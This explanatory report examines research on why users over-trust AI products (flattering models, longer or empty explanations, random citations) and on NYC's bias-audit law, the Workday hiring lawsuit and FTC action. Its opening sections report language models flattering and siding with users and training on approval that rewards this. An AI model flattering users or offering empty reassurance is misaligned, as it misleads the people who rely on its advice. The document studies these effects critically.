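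This is good evidence that warmth can make a product worse, but the researchers didn't measure whether users trusted the warm models more. Cheng and colleagues did vary tone in one experiment, and found that a friendly, informal style had a modest effect on how moral people thought the model was and no significant effect on how capable they thought it was. Being told they were right seems to have mattered more to people than a friendly tone.

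### Long answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 179 people to estimate the chance that a language model's answer was right. Participants saw each answer with a statement of how sure the model was, and for some questions they also saw a short or long explanation. For GPT-3.5, the short explanations were typically 34 words and the long ones 115.

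People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given a right answer and a wrong one, they would rate the right one higher about 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with none. Guessing would give 50%.

In the multiple-choice experiments, people then answered the question themselves and chose the model's answer 82% of the time. That figure covers explanations of every length, so it doesn't show that length changed what people did. The longer explanations came with the same answers, so they didn't change the product's accuracy, but a company could still raise users' confidence by making its chatbot write more.

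### Explanations with no content

An experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues suggests that people may respond to the form of an explanation more than to its content. A researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library copier. For a small job, 60% agreed when the researcher gave no reason, 94% when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing.

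*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested whether empty explanations could raise trust in a diet app. Thirty people chose meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations, one saw real ones, and one saw empty ones, such as that the app needed the mother's details because the algorithm required them.

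People who saw empty explanations reported about as much trust as those who saw real ones, and generally more than those who saw none. Four of the ten people in each group that saw explanations chose the salad, but nobody in the group that saw none did. The app made the same recommendation to everyone, so its advice was equally good in all three groups. With only ten people per group, a difference of four to none could be due to chance.

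Empty explanations don't always raise trust. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to use an AI's prediction to help them judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. People who saw bogus explanations followed the AI less often than those who saw none. Most people have opinions about songs, which may make a bad reason easier to notice.

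Citations can also reassure people without informing them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani et al., 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions. Some answers had no links, some had links to relevant web pages, and some had links taken at random from earlier questions. People trusted answers more when they had links, even random ones, though relevant links raised trust further. They checked links on fewer than 10% of the answers that had them, and checking only meant hovering over a link to see its address. When people checked random links, they trusted the answer no more than one without links.

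### Whether newer models have the same effects

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested explanations from DeepSeek's models, including R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. They gave high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with R1's answers, half of which were wrong. Each version had 25 participants. Four of the five versions gave these results:

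| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74% | 58% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues call the one-sided explanations and the written reasoning "persuasive but not informative". But in their own data, the written reasoning led people to accept more right answers and no more wrong ones. People made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers per version, so the differences in the last column could be due to chance. The arguments for and against look promising, but a similar design that Bansal and colleagues tried on an older system did not significantly improve people's decisions.

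The evidence on flattery is also fairly recent. The 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested in 2025 included GPT-5, and The Decoder reports that even the least flattering one sided with users far more often than people on Reddit did. A model can improve a lot on its developer's own test and still flatter users more than people do. After withdrawing its flattering ChatGPT update, OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 gave flattering replies to fewer than 6% of prompts designed to provoke them, down from 14.5%.

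The experiments on users' trust used older models. Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o, while Steyvers and colleagues used GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. Ibrahim and colleagues retrained models from 2024. These experiments can't show how strong the effects are in the products people use at the end of 2026.

### Why approval can select for the wrong features

Companies collect users' ratings of answers and train their models to produce more of what users rate highly. If users rate flattering answers slightly higher and can't see that the advice in them is worse, training will favour flattery, even if nobody intended it.

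Suppose a company compares two versions of a chatbot. The plain version is wrong 10% of the time and the warm version 17%. Users never approve of an answer when they notice an error in it. Of the remaining answers, they approve of 80% from the plain version and 84% from the warm version.

| | Plain version's approval | Warm version's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Users notice one error in five | 78% | 81% |
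| Users notice every error | 72% | 70% |

Suppose a company releases whichever version of its AI product users prefer, and the warm version makes 70% more errors than the plain one. The company will release the warm version if users miss most errors, and the plain one if they notice them all. The figure is invented, but the example shows that approval is a useful guide only when users can see the faults that matter.

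Similarly, participants in Palod and colleagues' study rated the one-sided argument helpful in 83% of cases and the arguments for and against in 72%. A company that chose by these ratings would pick the version where people accepted the most wrong answers.

Cheng and colleagues think training on users' satisfaction has probably already pushed models towards appeasement. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that human raters may reward warmth over accuracy. They also suggest that models may learn from human conversations, in which people often sacrifice honesty to be kind. Neither group measured what happened inside a company's training. People's stated intention to return to a flattering chatbot is also weaker evidence of a commercial benefit than a record of how many returned.

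### Whether users would notice bias

Visible errors do limit undeserved trust. People doubted the robot when it went wrong in front of them, and random links stopped raising trust once people looked at them. Users' mockery also gave OpenAI a reason to withdraw its flattering update, so customers can punish a company for a fault that everyone can see.

People can see some bias in what a product shows them. Anyone could see what was wrong with Gemini's pictures of German soldiers. If interview software showed applicants its transcript of their answers, those with unfamiliar accents could spot the mistakes at once.

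Most bias in a ranking tool is harder to see because it shows only when candidates are compared. If the tool gives a woman 58 but would have given a man with the same CV 61, the 58 doesn't look wrong to her or to the recruiter. *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024) reports a similar problem with explanations from language models. People generally trusted a response whatever kind of explanation came with it, but false explanations lowered their trust when they could rank several responses side by side. A job applicant has no other result to compare with her own, and a recruiter may never see the kind of error that would correct their trust in a biased tool.

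### Informing people and manipulating them

Eiband and colleagues compare the deceptive use of empty explanations to "dark patterns", which are screens designed to trick people. They quote the researcher Adrian Weller's warning that a company might offer an empty explanation "as a psychological tool to soothe users". But they also suggest that an app could use an empty explanation as a placeholder until it has enough information to give a real one. That seems wrong if users will mistake the placeholder for a real explanation. The app could instead tell them that it can't explain its advice yet.

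Palod and colleagues consider an explanation useful if it helps people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. This standard is close to Jacovi and colleagues' idea of warranted trust, and it judges a feature by its effect, so the same feature can pass in one case and fail in another. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, people were more confident in an answer when the model wrote "I am sure" than when it wrote "I am not sure". A company could have its chatbot write "I am sure" every time, which would raise users' confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were much better at judging which answers were likely to be right.

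Informing people sometimes means lowering their trust. The World Economic Forum quotes Ayanna Howard, one of the researchers on the robot experiment, as saying that designers should make robots reduce people's trust when that trust would harm them. The warning on CVs from countries rare in the ranking tool's data has the same purpose.

It is harder to say whether trust gained through warmth is undeserved, because people can value kindness for its own sake. A chatbot that gently tells a sad user that the earth is round has not manipulated anyone. Ibrahim and colleagues propose training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies, though they don't know whether this would preserve both warmth and honesty.

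Manipulation usually implies intent, and a company that tunes its product on approval may not intend to manipulate anyone. Cheng and colleagues would still hold the company accountable by having regulators require tests for flattery before release. A company whose tests had shown flattery could no longer call the effect accidental.

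## Whether bias audits and lawsuits give outsiders usable evidence

People who think trust belongs to institutions expect auditors, regulators and courts to find bias that a single applicant can't detect. Hiring is the best place to see whether they can. New York City has enforced a law on bias audits since July 2023, and a lawsuit over one company's screening software began a few months earlier.

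### What New York City's law requires

Local Law 144 was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains how the law works.

An employer first decides whether the law covers its tool. The tool must use statistics, machine learning or other AI to help choose whom to hire or promote, and it must "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions. The job must also be linked to an office in the city.

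Suppose the hospital group used its ranking tool for a New York office. The law applies if recruiters simply interview whoever ranks highest, but not if the ranking counts for no more than a recruiter's own reading of the CV. The software is the same in both cases, and applicants can't see how much weight recruiters give it.

If the law applies, an independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year. The city doesn't approve auditors, but an auditor can't work for the employer or the vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have been involved in developing or using the tool. A vendor may arrange the audit, but the employer remains responsible for it.

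The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. The auditor then calculates impact ratios, and may leave out any group that is less than 2% of the data. The law doesn't require figures for age or disability.

The employer publishes a summary on its website, including the rates, the ratios, the source of the data and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so it allows an employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.5 to publish that figure and keep using the tool, although other laws still forbid discrimination.

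Employers must tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that they use such a tool and what it assesses. A notice on the employer's careers page is enough. The notice has to explain how to request an accommodation, such as for a disability, but Wright and colleagues point out that the employer doesn't have to offer everyone a human review. An applicant who objects to the tool may have to apply elsewhere.

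New York City's code sets a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so using an unaudited tool for thirty days could cost an employer up to $44,000.

### Why a missing report proves little

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audit reports and notices as a determined job seeker might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, searching its website and its pages on two job sites. After checking the results, the researchers counted 18 employers with an audit report and 13 with a notice, including 11 that had both.

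The study can't show that any of the other 373 employers broke the law by not publishing a report. An employer might not use a hiring algorithm, or might have decided that its algorithm carries too little weight for the law to apply. It might have put its report on a page that the students missed, or it might have ignored the law. These cases look the same from outside, and Wright and colleagues call the resulting uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

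The sample leans towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, and 124 of the 391 had no New York jobs open at the time. Among the 267 that did, still only 5% had a report. The students didn't apply for any jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent directly to applicants.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were low, meaning below 0.8. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report with low ratios before the students began their search, and outsiders don't know why.

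Employers have a good reason to hide a bad result. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty under Local Law 144 at $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help the people suing.

Selective publication like this can make low ratios look much rarer than they are. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 60 of the audits contain a low ratio. If 90% of the employers with good results publish them and only 10% of the others do, the public will see 42 reports, six of which contain a low ratio. The problem will seem to affect one employer in seven when it affects three in five.

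### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every report they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. This took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central list and some employers replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, since one report can cover several tools or jobs. Two of the six researchers worked for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on this subject, but the team released its data for others to check.

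| What they examined | What they found |
|---|---|
| Source of the data | 75% of reports used results from real applicants, 16% used test data, and 9% left it unclear |
| Sex and race | 83% of audits lacked this information for some applicants |
| Low results | 53% of audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8 |
| Ratios above 1, which the city's definition rules out | 54% of audits had at least one |
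| Date the employer began using the tool, which the law requires | The researchers couldn't find it for 86% of audits |

The 53% is consistent with Wright and colleagues' nine low ratios out of 386 because the two figures measure different things. Wright and colleagues' reports contained about 30 ratios each. If each ratio had a 2% chance of being below 0.8, nearly half of such reports would include at least one low ratio. A single low ratio in a long report may therefore be due to chance.

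In the 116 audits, low ratios appeared only in comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of a White group's. The others showed no clear pattern.

The law allows test data when an employer has too few real results, but the city has set no standards for such data. One audit used applicant scores randomly generated by a computer. Random scores will be about equal across groups, however biased the real tool is. Another audit used test data in which every group had exactly the same selection rate. A reader who saw only the ratios would think both tools were fair.

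Some companies also claimed more than their audits could support. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features weren't influenced by any biases, but the public version seems to have left out the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it didn't know the sex or race of most applicants.

### How an audit can hide a low ratio

An honest auditor who follows the city's rules can still miss a large difference. Suppose 300 people from group A apply to the hospital group and the tool lets 90 (30%) through. Of the 200 applicants known to be from group B, it lets 54 (27%) through. The published ratio is 27 ÷ 30, or 0.90.

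Another 100 applicants didn't state their race. If all 100 were in group B and the tool let nine of them through, group B's true rate would be 63 out of 300, or 21%, and its ratio would be 0.70. The city forbids auditors from using software to guess applicants' race, so the audit would report these 100 people only as unknown.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far such gaps could change the published results. They assumed that everyone with missing information belonged to one group, and that the tool had selected either none of them or all of them. In the example, group B's ratio could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.71. In the real audits that gave enough information, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8.

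They acknowledge that this is an extreme assumption. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants belonged to the groups in the same proportions as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%. Both figures show how often the published information is too incomplete to rule out a low ratio, and neither is an estimate of how many tools are biased.

Pooling can hide a low ratio even if every applicant answers every question. The city lets an auditor combine results from several employers that use the same tool, including employers hiring for different kinds of work. Here the hospital group's results are combined with those of other employers:

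| | Group A let through | Group B let through | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital group | 60 of 200 (30%) | 18 of 100 (18%) | 0.60 |
| Other employers | 540 of 1,800 (30%) | 270 of 900 (30%) | 1.00 |
| Pooled audit | 600 of 2,000 (30%) | 288 of 1,000 (28.8%) | 0.96 |

The hospital group could truthfully publish 0.96. It would have to contribute its own data, unless it was using the tool for the first time, but it wouldn't have to publish its results separately. Gerchick and colleagues found that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted reports on HireVue's tools that appeared to share results from the same analyses. The researchers often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data was in its audit.

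Using the median can also be misleading, because few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose 200 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for one post, and 100 from each group score above the median. The audit will report a perfect ratio of 1. But if the recruiter interviews only the top ten, and nine of them are from group A, the ratio of interview rates is 0.11.

### How the city checked employers

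Someone with legal powers could ask for the information that these reports leave out, but the city rarely did so in the first two years. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits.

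Timko and Schmidt, whose employer, DCI, sells these audits, explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and the public posting of results. The 17 violations are only potential because nobody had fully investigated them. All 32 companies had published something, so the comparison doesn't show how many other employers were using a tool without any audit.

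The department relied mainly on complaints and received few. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls went to the wrong place. One caller was told to complain to the employer they were accusing. Applicants who don't know that an employer used a tool won't call to complain about it.

The department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all 17 potential violations.

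Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money, more staff, a new research division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. Levine's early priorities include algorithmic decision-making, pricing and subscriptions. The firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use before the department asks.

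Cunningham and Witt (2026) report that since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell people about their use of AI in employment decisions and has banned its discriminatory use. National Law Review also describes a broad AI law in Connecticut (SB5). The Illinois ban addresses discrimination more directly than New York's duty to publish, but an applicant who thinks an employer has violated the ban still needs evidence.

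### The lawsuit against Workday

A court can order a company to hand over evidence it would never publish. *Mobley v. Workday* is the most closely watched attempt to use that power against AI hiring software. Derek Mobley says that from 2018 he applied for 80 to 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software. According to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025), he complained to the federal employment regulator in June 2021. The regulator dismissed his complaint in November 2022, and he sued in February 2023.

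Mobley alleges that Workday's system for recommending applicants discriminates by race, age and disability. Four other people over 40 joined his lawsuit. They say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and almost never got an interview, according to an order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

Rejected applicants would normally sue the employer, so the court first had to decide whether they could sue a software vendor. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court refused to treat Workday as an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the court accepted that Workday could be the employers' "agent", since they had plausibly handed it some of the work of rejecting and advancing applicants. The ranking tool's vendor could face a similar claim if the hospital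 group let the tool make such decisions.

In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants can choose to join. The main issue is whether Workday's system has a disparate impact on people over 40, meaning that it disadvantages them disproportionately, whether or not anyone intended this. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that Lin thought the same evidence could settle that question for the whole group, even though employers gave the system's recommendations different weight. Workday can still argue later that the applicants' situations differ too much.

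Lin has already ordered Workday to disclose a list of customers that had switched on its AI features, and the two sides have argued over which products counted, HR Dive reports. Applicants aged 40 and over then had until 7 March 2026 to join the case, according to *Federal court authorizes notice in lawsuit challenging AI hiring software* (2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers, Wiggins Childs and Winston Cooks.

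In March 2026, Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law doesn't cover job applicants. As HR Dive reports, she also dismissed some claims under California law and one woman's disability claim, but let the plaintiffs rewrite them.

On 22 June, Judge Lin let most of the rewritten claims proceed, according to *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal. She held that California's discrimination law could apply to applicants and jobs outside the state because Workday had allegedly broken it from its California headquarters. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it improperly. In July she refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

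The June ruling also let the disability claim go ahead. The woman who brought it has asthma and has survived cancer. She alleges that Workday's software screened her out through "proxy indicators" of illness, such as gaps in her employment history. In her new complaint, she connected her rejections to medical leave and to patterns of treatment and recovery, HR Dive reports.

Workday calls the claims false. It says its tools don't make hiring decisions and look "only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability". This doesn't fully answer the claim about proxies, since a career gap can stand in for illness. Workday also says it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they don't harm protected groups. This is a better answer, because good tests could show whether people with gaps caused by illness do worse than equally suitable applicants.

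In May 2026 a magistrate judge denied the plaintiffs' request for Workday's bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protects the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results. Privilege serves a good purpose, since a company that fears exposure may not ask its lawyers whether its product is legal. But it also lets Workday tell the public that it tests for bias while withholding the results from the people suing it.

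No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. The rulings in March and June 2026 were on motions to dismiss, where a judge decides whether the plaintiffs would have a legal case if all their allegations were true. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, calls such a motion a legal "So what?" Eight years after Mobley's first application, the plaintiffs still have to prove their allegations.

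### Claims to have no bias

Regulators can also ask whether a company has evidence for what it advertises. In December 2024 the FTC accused IntelliVision, which sells face recognition software, of claiming without adequate evidence that its software had no racial or gender bias. In a settlement, the company agreed not to make claims about the software's accuracy or bias without proper tests.

This kind of case can be simpler than a discrimination lawsuit. The FTC only had to show that the company had made a factual claim it couldn't support. It didn't have to find a person the software had harmed or choose the right measure of fairness.

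A ban on false claims applies only to companies that make claims. IntelliVision could comply by advertising its software without mentioning bias, and the software company could do the same with its ranking tool. New York City's ban on deceptive trade practices is even narrower because it covers consumer goods and services, according to WilmerHale. It probably doesn't cover a hiring tool sold to a hospital group.

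### What each check reveals, and when

| | What outsiders can learn | Who can see it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit under Local Law 144 | Selection rates by sex and race, perhaps pooled with other employers' | Anyone who finds the web page | Before the employer first uses the tool, then every year |
| Discrimination lawsuit | Internal records, and eventually a court's judgment | Mainly the two sides, though rulings are public | Years after the rejection |
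| Action over false claims | Whether the company had evidence for its advertising | Everyone, once the regulator publishes its case | After the company has made the claim |

The audit comes early enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply, but it is least informative then, because an auditor can examine only test data or other employers' results until the hospital group has used the ranking tool. Even a later audit wouldn't cover age or disability, which are central to the case against Workday. A lawsuit can cover both, but it comes too late to help an applicant get the job.

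Audits and lawsuits can also weaken each other. The threat of a lawsuit gives employers a reason not to publish a bad audit and vendors a reason to let their lawyers run the bias tests. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body has promised to protect employers that publish honestly. Such protection would probably lead employers to publish more low ratios, but full immunity would deprive rejected applicants of some of their best evidence. A law could instead protect employers for a limited time while they correct the tool.

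Gerchick and colleagues propose a simpler change that needs no immunity. Employers would have to register an audit with the city before using a tool, and the city would keep every report on one public website. Auditors would give figures at the cut-offs employers actually use and show how much the missing information could change those figures. Officials would still have to check whether employers without a registered audit were using a tool. An applicant to the hospital group could then look up the ranking tool in a few minutes, whereas Cornell's students often searched for half an hour and found nothing.
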